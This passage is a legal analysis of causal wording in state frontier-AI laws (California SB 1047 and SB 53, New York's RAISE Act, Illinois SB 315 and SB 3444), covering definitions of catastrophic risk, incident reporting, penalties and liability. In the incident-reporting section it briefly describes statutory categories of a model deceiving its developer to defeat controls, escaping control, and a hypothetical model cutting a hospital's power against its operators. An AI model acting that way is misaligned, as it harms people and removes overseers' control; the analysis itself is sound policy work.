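Lawyers summarising the bill treated this sentence differently. Under the heading "Legal defense", Baker McKenzie wrote that a defendant would not be liable unless its activities were a substantial factor in "enabling or increasing the likelihood of" the harm. The June text has "bringing about the harm". The paraphrase seems to mix in wording from the March version, and it is easier to satisfy, because advice can make an attack likelier without doing much to bring it about. The word "defense" is also doubtful. A defendant usually has to prove a defence, but these conditions were part of the definition of critical harm, so the attorney general would presumably have had to prove them. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) sets out the rest of the definition in detail but omits this sentence, so a reader would think that "materially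 enabled" was the whole causal test.

The bill's prints are easy to mix up. Cooley attributes an annual audit and whistleblower protections to the law Hochul signed in December 2025, but both were in the March print and were gone by 9 June.

The bill's sponsors described its purpose as addressing human misuse. Senator Andrew Gounardes said in a statement published by the New York State Senate that the biggest developers would have to plan for safety "so their products aren't used to hurt people". Bores told Pluribus News, in *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, that he had narrowed and simplified the bill, though an industry coalition still opposed it.

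The best-known objections were not about the causal wording. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, who called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. He replies that it would not have applied to any of them. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised the authority that the bill gave to the state's executive agencies. The three conditions are relevant to that complaint because words like "substantial", "probable" and "reasonably" give an attorney general wide discretion over whom to sue. But the conditions also protect the developer, which wins if any one of them is not met.

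### Was the test ever in force?

The 2025 act was probably in effect for eight days. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so the ninetieth day was 19 March 2026, the date Baker McKenzie also gives. She signed the replacement, S8828, on 27 March.

According to the New York State Senate's copy of S8828, section 3 of the bill took effect immediately and changed the start date of the 2025 act to 1 January 2027. Section 2 repeals the old article and inserts the new one on the date the 2025 act takes effect. The old article will therefore take effect and be repealed at the same moment, so the three conditions will not apply even for a day.

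From 19 to 27 March 2026, nothing had yet altered the act's original start date. The more natural reading is that the act did start and S8828 then suspended it, since an amendment signed on 27 March does not obviously change what the law was on the 20th. A developer might still argue that the rewritten date meant the act had never started. The test would have mattered only if a developer had caused a disaster or deployed a dangerously capable model that week, and the attorney general had built a case on a definition that the governor had already agreed to replace.

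S8828 has no equivalent of the sentence. The amended RAISE Act contains no special rule for harm that a person inflicts, except a clause, also in the 2025 text, that lets developers argue that someone else may be responsible.

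## What does "materially contribute" require in SB 53?

New York's legislators replaced those three conditions with a definition copied from California's SB 53. The definition is one sentence, section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. The table divides that sentence into parts, using the text in AGORA's copy of the act.

| Words in the definition | What they add |
|---|---|
| "a foreseeable and material risk that" | Someone could have seen the danger beforehand, and it was serious enough to matter |
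| "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" | The conduct whose effects count |
| "will materially contribute to" | The link between that conduct and the harm |
| death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it | The harm |
| "arising from a single incident" | The link between the harm and one event |
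| "involving a frontier model doing any of the following" | The link between that event and a model, which must give expert help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control |

All six parts must be present. "Arising from" and "involving" also describe connections, and lawyers would usually treat both as looser than "caused by".

### A material risk and a material contribution

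In this sentence, the "material" in "material risk" concerns how serious the danger is, while the "materially" in "materially contribute" concerns how much the developer's activity would matter if the disaster happened.

A developer has to judge the probability and the contribution separately, because one is often high when the other is low. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that some future mass murderer will use its chatbot to edit an email. This is not a catastrophic risk, because the chatbot's contribution is trivial. Another company might have a model that could guide a beginner through every step of making a nerve agent, but keep it on an isolated machine that only three employees can use. The model would contribute enormously to an attack, but the chance of an attack might be too small to count as material.

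The act gives no figure for either. Since every harm in the definition is a catastrophe, "material" before "risk" must mainly exclude remote risks, and a fairly small probability should be enough. The word "probable" in the 2025 RAISE text left it unclear whether a small probability was enough, but SB 53 requires only a foreseeable risk.

The word "will" describes the event that might happen, as in "there is a risk that it will rain", so it does not raise the standard. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, paraphrases the link as "could cause", which preserves the uncertainty but omits the idea of contribution.

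Safeguards complicate the estimate, because a developer whose filters make misuse very unlikely could argue that no material risk remains, so its safety plan has no catastrophic risk to address. The drafters mostly avoided this problem by using looser words in the duties. The plan must cover thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and steps to reduce "the potential for" such risks. A developer therefore has to assess a dangerous capability even if it believes its filters work.

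### The developer's activity

In SB 53, the subject of "contribute" is the developer's activity. SB 1047 had separate tests for the model and the developer, while SB 53 has a single test for the developer. The model appears at the end of the sentence as a participant in the incident.

The list of activities is very broad. "Development" alone covers nearly everything a model later does, because a model cannot do anything unless a company first develops it. Absurdly, if a fire at a data centre killed sixty people while a company was training a frontier model there, the model's development would have contributed to their deaths. The end of the statutory sentence excludes the fire, because no model helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

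SB 53 defines "deployment" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a model for anyone to download therefore counts, even if others then alter it. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. An accident during such an evaluation could still fall under "development", or under "use" if the developer's own staff were running the model.

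The sentence also refers twice to "a frontier model" and does not require the two to be the same. Suppose one company's model writes much of the code and training data for a rival's model, which then escapes and steals $2 billion. On a literal reading, the first company's deployment of a frontier model may have materially contributed to an incident involving a frontier model. The drafters probably had a single model in mind, but they did not write "that model", and the act ends with an instruction to construe it liberally. The first company would therefore have to argue that both references mean the same model.

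### Does the verb cover property damage?

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a risk that the developer's activity will materially contribute to deaths or injuries "or result in" more than $1 billion of damage. Under that paraphrase, property damage requires a different and probably tighter causal link than deaths or injuries do. A dirty bomb that contaminated a business district but killed nobody would count only if the developer's activity resulted in the damage. One that killed sixty people would count if the activity materially contributed to the deaths.

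The words "or result in" do not appear in the Illinois, California or New York definitions. Without them, "materially contribute to" is the only verb that can apply to the billion dollars in damage. The firm's earlier alert, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, uses that single verb for both kinds of harm. So does the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, which lists the deaths and the damage as two bullet points under "materially contribute to either". The extra words are almost certainly a slip made while breaking up a long sentence.

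The words "arising from a single incident" raise the opposite problem because they come straight after "property", and judges sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the nearest item before it. If they did so here, the deaths would not have to come from a single incident or involve any listed behaviour by a model, and the definition would again cover the data-centre fire. The committee's staff applied the phrase to both kinds of harm, and the definition makes little sense otherwise.

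The July version of this sentence covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted version covers only a "single incident". If a poisoner killed ten people at each of six stations over a month, that would clearly be a course of conduct, but it is uncertain whether it would be one incident or six. The deleted words would have settled the matter. Legislators also lowered the number of victims from more than 100 to more than 50.

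A developer could also dispute how much of the harm its activity contributed to. Suppose the man with the toxin could have killed forty people without help, but the chatbot's advice made the toxin stronger and he killed sixty. If only the additional deaths count, the chatbot contributed to twenty, which is too few to meet the threshold. But the stronger toxin killed all sixty, and nobody could identify the forty who would have died anyway, so a court would probably treat the chatbot as contributing to the whole attack. Monetary damage is easier to divide, so if the advice raised the damage from a dirty bomb from $900 million to $1.1 billion, the developer has a better argument that it contributed to only $200 million. However, the definition does not provide for dividing the harm in this way, and its threshold seems to apply to the incident's total.

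### From "will result in" to "will materially contribute"

SB 1047 had used "materially contribute" before 2025 in a minor provision, its exclusion for harm done by a model together with other software. That exclusion concerned whether the model had materially contributed to what the other software could do. SB 53 kept a similar exclusion and added the phrase to the main definition.

Legislators added "materially contribute" to SB 53's main definition between March and July 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) has an early text, from when the bill mainly protected whistleblowers. That text defined its central term, "critical risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activity "will result in" mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyses the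 27 March version, uses the same verb. The July staff analysis describes the 8 July version, which has "will materially contribute to". According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), legislators amended the bill twice in that period, on 23 May and 8 July. The new verb is more likely to date from July, because by then Wiener had turned the whistleblower bill into one about safety plans and incident reports, but the May amendments could have introduced it.

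"Result in" was an awkward fit for a bill about misuse. If a man poisoned a railway station with a chatbot's help, people would not ordinarily say the deaths resulted from the company's decision to release the chatbot, but they might well agree that the release contributed. SB 53's findings list "biological attacks" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, so legislators plainly wanted to cover cases where AI helps people cause harm.

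The looser verb came with a stricter description of the event. In the March text, the harm only had to happen "through" one of four events, such as "a cyberattack" or the creation and release of a weapon, neither of which required a model to take part. That left the verb as nearly the only limit on what counted. By July, the incident had to involve a "dangerous capability" of a model, such as the capacity to give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. Polishing an email is not expert-level assistance with a toxin, so it would not qualify under either verb. The looser verb therefore does not by itself show that the July definition was broader overall.

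None of the three committee analyses of SB 53, from April, July and September, explains the change of verb. The July analysis comes closest, linking the whole definition to advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The staff wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end".

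Marginal risk and material contribution can give very different estimates of a model's risk. Suppose the annual chance of a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people is 1% without any frontier models and 1.2% with a certain model on sale. Suppose also that, once the model is on sale, any attacker will almost certainly use it to solve a serious problem in the laboratory. The marginal risk from the model is 0.2 percentage points. The risk of an attack to which the model contributes is close to 1.2%, six times as much, because it includes attacks that would have happened anyway. The two figures match only if "materially contribute" excludes every attack that would have happened without the model, as a strict but-for test would.

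The larger figure fits the definition's words better, because they mention contribution to a harm but not an increase in risk. The staff's explanation favours the smaller figure. It is useful evidence of what information legislators had, but it comments on the definition as a whole, mostly on which dangers deserve attention, and a judge would be reluctant to derive a but-for test from it. After the July version, however, legislators added an exclusion for publicly accessible information, which does contain a comparison with other sources.

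People close to the bill kept using the old verb, "result in", long after it had been removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is its second analysis of the bill, written for a hearing on 11 September. It opens by describing risks that "would result in" more than 50 deaths, but the next page gives the bill's actual definition, which uses "materially contribute". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, which covered the bill's passage, also uses "will result in". These summaries look more like convenient shorthand than evidence that the two verbs mean the same thing, though a developer could cite them to argue that. A court would give more weight to the amendment, because judges usually assume that legislators who replace one word with another want a different meaning.

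### Does a reportable incident need a tighter link?

SB 53 uses other causal words to define critical safety incidents, which developers must report. The four kinds of incident differ in the causal link and the amount of harm they require.

| Incident | Causal words | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authority | "results in" | One death or bodily injury |
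| A catastrophic risk comes about | "resulting from the materialization of" | Apparently the full catastrophe |
| A developer loses control of a model | "causing" | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None |

(Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

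For a catastrophe, the required link between the developer and the harm is no tighter than in the definition of the risk. The risk is that the developer's activity will materially contribute to a disaster, so it materialises when the activity does so. "Resulting from" connects the harm with that event, not with the developer. If the chatbot's advice materially contributed to 120 deaths at the station, and the developer could have foreseen such an attack, the deaths result from the materialisation of the risk and need not also have "resulted from" the developer's own conduct.

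Stolen weights require a tighter causal link, because this item says "results in" without relying on "materially contribute", and judges often read such wording as requiring a but-for cause. The link also has to start with the theft rather than with the model's advice. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and uses his copy to work out how to fatally poison his business partner. If the public version of the model would have given him the same advice, the advice may have contributed to the death, but the death did not result from the theft, and the developer has nothing to report under this item. If the public version would have refused to answer him, the theft did make a difference, and a single death is enough to require a report.

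"Causing" works similarly for loss of control. If a model ignores its operators and cuts the power to a hospital, and a patient dies, the loss of control caused the death. If an operator had ordered the power cut by mistake, the model would still have caused the death, but not through a loss of control. These two kinds of incident therefore require a stronger causal connection than a catastrophic risk does, but a much smaller harm. A developer could have to report one death from a stolen model, while a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 victims.

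Legislators added the causal wording for stolen weights late. In July, the bill counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The version of 5 September covered only access that results in death or injury. The September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and describes it as limiting some categories to those that "actually result in harm". Legislators also removed property damage from the item on loss of control. It is unclear who asked for the changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener could not recall the details when a reporter asked him about the late amendments in general soon after the vote, and that a spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved.

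(The act's whistleblower chapter has its own copy of the incident definition, which differs slightly. There, stolen weights also count if the theft results in damage to property. Nothing in the act explains the difference, which could be a leftover from an earlier draft.)

The harm requirement leaves two gaps. The first is an attack that falls short of a catastrophe. If the chatbot gives expert help with the toxin but the man kills only thirty people, then on a literal reading the risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialised. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer, so the developer would have no incident to report. A court might answer that the danger the developer foresaw did come about, with fewer victims than it might have had. The instruction to construe the act liberally would help that argument, but the literal reading is still more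 natural.

The other gap is an attack that has not happened yet. In July the committee's staff explained a new duty to alert the police quickly, and gave as an example a developer's discovery that its model had "helped develop a bioweapon". Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of a critical safety incident. The enacted version of the duty requires a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. But a weapon that nobody has released has not yet caused the harm that the catastrophe item requires, and it doesn't fit the other three kinds of incident either. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the definition doesn't match the example its supporters gave.

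### The New York and Illinois copies

New York and Illinois copied both definitions. In the New York State Senate's text of S8828, the definition of catastrophic risk matches California's word for word, except that it spells out "fifty", gives the billion only in words and adds a linking "or" in its lists. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, in the version before final passage, differs only in similar ways. Both states also list the same four kinds of incident, with "results in", "resulting from" and "causing" in the same places, so their texts have the same two gaps as California's.

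Illinois defines deployment slightly more narrowly than California does. Both exclude giving a model to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating it, and Illinois also excludes giving it to them mainly for "researching" it.

The states also differ in how sure a developer must be before the reporting deadline starts to run. California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. After the attack at the station, a developer might find the man's questions in its records on the first day but need two months to establish whether he had followed the answers. In New York, it would probably have to report within three days of finding the questions. In California, it could argue that it had discovered only a suspicious conversation, and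 that the 15 days would not start until it knew the conversation had contributed to the deaths.

No California court had interpreted "materially contribute" when New York and Illinois adopted the phrase. Judges in those states therefore cannot rely on the common presumption that legislators who copy another state's law also accept how that state's courts have read it. A future California decision would be persuasive in New York and Illinois, but not binding.

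### Who could clarify the phrase?

Neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor New York's Department of Financial Services appears to have published guidance on what "materially contribute" means. California's office has little power to do so. It runs the incident reporting system, and SB 53 lets it adopt regulations only to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to review any others, including "catastrophic risk".

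The office's annual summaries of incidents, which also begin in 2027, could give some indirect evidence. Developers must state on the office's reporting form why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer that reports a catastrophe will have to explain how its activity contributed. But the summaries will be anonymous and combined, and may include very little of that reasoning.

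New York is more likely to issue an official interpretation. Its act has a section on "rulemaking authority" and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. From 2028, that office must also report each year on any changes it recommends to the act. Illinois's emergency management agency has a similar duty from 2029. These recommendations could show where the agencies find the phrase hard to apply, though they would not change the definition.

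Until then, developers are largely interpreting the phrase for themselves. SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these often amount to a view of how much help is too much. The July analysis quotes two examples from before the act. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was a model that could "significantly assist" with high-impact attacks, cutting the overall cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Google's tenfold saving is much more definite than "materially", but OpenAI's "meaningfully" is about as vague. Neither would bind a court, and a court could find that a model had materially contributed to an attack by making it only three times cheaper.

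## What follows in law once the link is met?

Suppose a court finds that the chatbot materially enabled the man with the toxin, and that its developer materially contributed to 120 deaths by releasing the chatbot. None of the five texts would make the developer pay on those findings alone. Under SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text, the attorney general would also have had to show that the developer broke one of the act's rules. Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, a developer that published its safety plan, followed it, told the truth and reported the attack on time owes no penalty, regardless of how much its model contributed to the deaths.

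### SB 1047's second causal link

In SB 1047, "caused or materially enabled" set the scope of the duty of reasonable care and of the ban on release. The main penalty depended on a different link. Under section 22606 of the California Legislature's enrolled text, the attorney general could recover it for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", causes harm to property or theft, or poses an imminent threat to public safety.

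The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A first violation could therefore have brought a penalty of up to about $10 million for a model just above the bill's $100 million cost threshold, or $100 million for a billion-dollar training run.

This second link leaves out "materially enabled", and it starts from the developer's violation. Suppose the developer released the chatbot without running the required tests. If the tests would have revealed the danger and led the developer to add a filter that stopped the man, the violation caused the deaths. If the developer's only violation was publishing its safety protocol a week late, the delay made no difference to the man, and the attorney general could not have collected the penalty on the basis of the deaths.

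The imminent-threat language was easier to satisfy because it required no injury. Releasing a chatbot that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent would probably qualify before anyone had used it that way. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which required only a violation, and damages, including punitive damages.

### Did the $500 million threshold limit liability?

Some press accounts in 2024 said that developers would be liable if their models led to mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Some readers of the bill objected that the penalty clause contains no such threshold. They asked whether the state could fine a company 10% of its training costs if its self-driving car killed one person and its safety protocol was much worse than its competitors' protocols. Others replied that the threshold still mattered because the duty of care concerned critical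 harm.

Both sides had a point, because the critical harm threshold limited what developers had to guard against but not which injuries could lead to a penalty. One death is enough for the penalty, and the clause sets no minimum for property damage. But the developer must first break a rule, and the central rules concern critical harm. The car company may have neglected to test its model for help with biological weapons, but better tests of that kind would not have made the car brake, so the violation did not cause the death. If a developer instead guards a model so badly that a thief steals a copy and uses it to poison one person, the violation does cause the death, because SB 1047 required reasonable protection against unauthorised access. The penalty is then available even though nothing close to a critical harm has occurred.

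A developer that had taken reasonable care and followed the bill's other rules owed nothing under it even after a critical harm, so the press accounts also overstated developers' liability. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts were to consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

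Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, mentions a less accurate complaint from 2024 that developers could go to jail if people misused their products. The remedies in section 22606 are all civil.

### Penalties that need no injury

The causal phrase in the 2025 RAISE text set the scope of a ban on deployment. The New York State Senate's June print allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, whether or not the violation hurt anyone. The attorney general would have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including the causal link that the definition requires.

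The causal phrase in SB 53 helps determine what developers must assess, publish and report. The bill does not ban deployment. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety framework, fails to report an incident, or does not follow that framework. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same grounds. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text of SB 315 adds failure to have an annual independent audit, which is required from 2028.

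| Text | What leads to a penalty | Maximum penalty | Injunction in the penalty section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A violation that causes death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or is an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Yes |
| 2025 RAISE text | Any violation of the section on safeguards, deployment and disclosure | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
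| SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| Amended RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53, plus missing audits | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's higher penalty for repeat violations among the main differences from California. Both figures are small for the companies concerned. The penalties in the table for the three later laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but these penalty sections do not cover them. (New York and Illinois separately charge large developers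 $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement about the company.)

Most cases under these laws would therefore not require proof that a model contributed to anyone's death. The exception is a case over an unreported incident. If the developer never reported the attack at the station, an attorney general seeking a $1 million fine would have to show that there was a critical safety incident to report. For a catastrophe, that means showing that the developer's activity materially contributed to the 120 deaths and that the risk was foreseeable.

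The phrase can also matter in a case about false statements. If a company announces that its chatbot poses no catastrophic risk, whether that is true depends partly on how much help counts as a material contribution. But all three laws excuse a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A developer that relied on a defensible narrow reading would probably be excused, even if a court later preferred a broader one.

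In a case about whether a developer followed its own framework, the framework's wording largely replaces the statute's. If the framework promises a certain filter on any model that could "significantly assist" a poisoner, the attorney general has to prove only that the company released such a model without the filter. A company that makes precise promises is easier to sue than one that makes vague ones. New York slightly reduces the advantage of vague promises by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the listed subjects, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the developer "approaches" them.

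### How the wording could reach a victim's lawsuit

The families of the people killed at the station cannot sue under any of these texts. Both New York versions and the Illinois law expressly create no private right of action, meaning individuals cannot sue over violations under them. The California texts have no such clause, but California judges do not usually infer a right to sue when a law doesn't mention one, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

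All five texts describe their duties as "cumulative" with duties under other law, and they do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". A family can therefore sue the developer for negligence over a death, just as it could without the frontier AI law. It would not need to prove that the developer "materially contributed" to the death in the statutory sense, but it would have to satisfy the tort rules on causation.

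The AI laws could still help the family prove that the developer was careless. Under a doctrine called *negligence per se*, a court can treat the breach of a safety law as a failure to take reasonable care. If a city ordinance requires working locks on hotel doors, an injured guest can point to the ordinance instead of arguing about what a sensible hotel would have done. The effect of a breach varies by state. In California it creates a presumption of negligence that the hotel can rebut, and in Illinois it is evidence of negligence. In New York, breach of a state statute that sets a specific duty generally establishes negligence. The guest must still show that the breach led to her injury and that the ordinance exists to prevent injuries of that kind.

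SB 1047 would have helped families more, because it required specific precautions such as cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down. Most duties in SB 53 concern paperwork, and a developer's failure to publish a transparency report would not have helped the man make his toxin. The duty to comply with the framework is more promising. If the developer promised in its framework to screen questions about toxins, and its engineers switched off the screen to save money, the family could argue that the developer broke the statute and that the man got his answers as a result.

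The developer would reply that legislators did not choose this precaution, and that companies would promise less if their promises became legal standards of care. I expect many judges to take this argument seriously, although the statute requires companies to keep those promises. In New York and Illinois, the developer would add that the family was using tort law to get the private right to sue that legislators had refused to create. Judges have disagreed about that argument under other statutes.

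The definition of catastrophic risk could also become an issue in the family's lawsuit. If the man had poisoned only one person, the developer would argue that a single death is not the kind of catastrophe the statute exists to prevent. It could make a similar argument if the chatbot had only polished his email, because the statute concerns material contributions. A family that relied on the statute might therefore have to satisfy its causal phrase as well as the ordinary tort rules.

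Even if a court rejects negligence per se, a jury can consider the developer's framework as evidence of what it foresaw and which precautions it thought practical. If the developer wrote before release that its model could help novices with known toxins, it could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. Because the laws require large developers to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, families can read much of this before they sue. The same documents can help a developer that followed a plan at least as careful as its competitors', but they would rarely settle the case, since a whole industry can be careless. The family would also quote the findings at the start of SB 53 and S8828, which refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, though the findings impose no duty.

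An incident report could be more damaging, because reporting a catastrophe implies that the developer's activity materially contributed to the deaths. The three laws exempt these reports from public records requests, but they do not expressly prevent a victim's family from seeking a copy from the developer during a lawsuit. The developer could protect itself by stating in the report that it was reporting a reasonable belief and did not accept responsibility.

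### Can the developer blame someone else?

Section 1427(3) of New York's law helps with this problem by providing that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The argument may still fail. The clause would matter little in most penalty cases, where the issue is a missing document or a broken promise. It would be more useful in the family's lawsuit if the family claimed that the developer's incident report had settled who was responsible.

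(The 2025 version began "Nothing in this subdivision", although the subdivision contained only that sentence. Read literally, it preserved nothing. S8828 corrected this to "Nothing in this article".)

SB 53 has no equivalent. The nearest Californian provision is in a separate law that covers all kinds of AI, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a Californian developer could still blame the man with the toxin. In New York, a developer might try to argue that the model's own unpredictable behaviour was the responsible "factor".

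SB 315 has no equivalent of the New York clause either. This probably makes little difference, because defendants in Illinois can already argue under ordinary tort law that someone else caused the injury.

### When the same phrase protects the developer

Illinois also considered a bill that used the older causal phrase for the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not intentionally or recklessly cause, if it had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model and published a report on the model at release. The definition of critical harm closely resembles New York's from 2025, covering 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, "caused or materially enabled by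 a frontier model".

A broad reading of "materially enabled" would have given developers more to guard against under SB 1047 but more immunity under SB 3444. After the attack at the station, the developer's lawyers would have argued that the chatbot materially enabled the deaths. The families could hardly have denied it, since their own case depended on showing that the chatbot had contributed. They also could not have escaped the immunity by arguing that the man, not the chatbot, caused the deaths, because "materially enabled" covers that case.

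Cunningham's bill, SB 3444, also lacks the limits that other legislators placed on the phrase. The 2025 RAISE text set three conditions for harm inflicted by a person, and SB 1047 excluded harm from publicly accessible information. These limits reduced developers' duties there, but would have reduced their immunity in SB 3444. The exception for bad conduct is also narrower than the immunity. A developer loses protection if it recklessly "cause[d]" the harm, but the bill does not mention recklessly enabling it. A judge might treat "cause" as shorthand for both, but a developer that recklessly released a dangerous chatbot could argue that it only enabled the crime.

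In a liability shield, the threshold can perversely make it harder to sue when the harm is greater. If the man killed 99 people and injured nobody else, their families could sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. If he killed 100, the families would have to prove recklessness or intent, unless the developer had not met the publication conditions.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), an Illinois news site's roundup, quotes Wired's report that the company had until then mostly opposed bills that could have made AI labs liable. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. A fuller case for a liability shield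 would be that damages from one disaster could bankrupt a developer, and that promising immunity gives companies a reason to take stated precautions.

SB 3444 required very little in return for immunity. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and nobody outside the company had to check it. A developer could have abandoned its protocol after release and kept its immunity. It could also have skipped both publications if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Compliance with another state's similar law also counted, so a developer already following SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

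Critics focused on this exchange. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to requiring intent or recklessness, because companies are typically liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault. Courts do apply that rule to activities such as blasting, but it is far from clear that they would apply it to releasing a chatbot. Lior's objection still has force under ordinary negligence law, which requires proof only of carelessness, and that is much easier to prove than recklessness. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, because ordinary law would still have applied to smaller harms,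 but Weil's description is fair for the disasters the bill covered.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the company did not support "the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been silent on the safe harbour. Her account is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which makes the protocol and the report conditions for immunity and would have almost no content without that immunity. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company instead endorsed SB 315, which leaves existing remedies in place.

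SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Unless legislators revive it, the bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

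## Which harms count when people or other software do part of the work?

Each text applies its causal phrase only to certain kinds of event, so the list of events often decides whether a harm counts, regardless of the causal verb. Suppose criminals direct an AI agent through an attack on a power grid and approve its main steps, while the agent does nine-tenths of the work. Most people would agree that the agent contributed materially to the blackout. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the attack, because the criminals supervised it. SB 1047 would have covered it, because its item on cyberattacks applied with or without human supervision.

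### The lists of covered events

The table compares the California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047, the 2025 RAISE text as AGORA reproduces it, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Kind of event | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Creation or use that results in mass casualties | Creation or use | A frontier model gives "expert-level assistance" in creation or release |
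| Cyberattack | A model conducts an attack on critical infrastructure, or gives "precise instructions" for one | No separate item | A frontier model conducts any cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Other crimes by a model | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision | The same crimes, with "no meaningful human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with the same condition as for cyberattacks |
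| Escape from control | No separate item | No separate item | A frontier model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Anything else | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

New York and Illinois later adopted SB 53's definition, including its list. The signed Illinois law kept the condition on cyberattacks, as the summary by Latham & Watkins shows.

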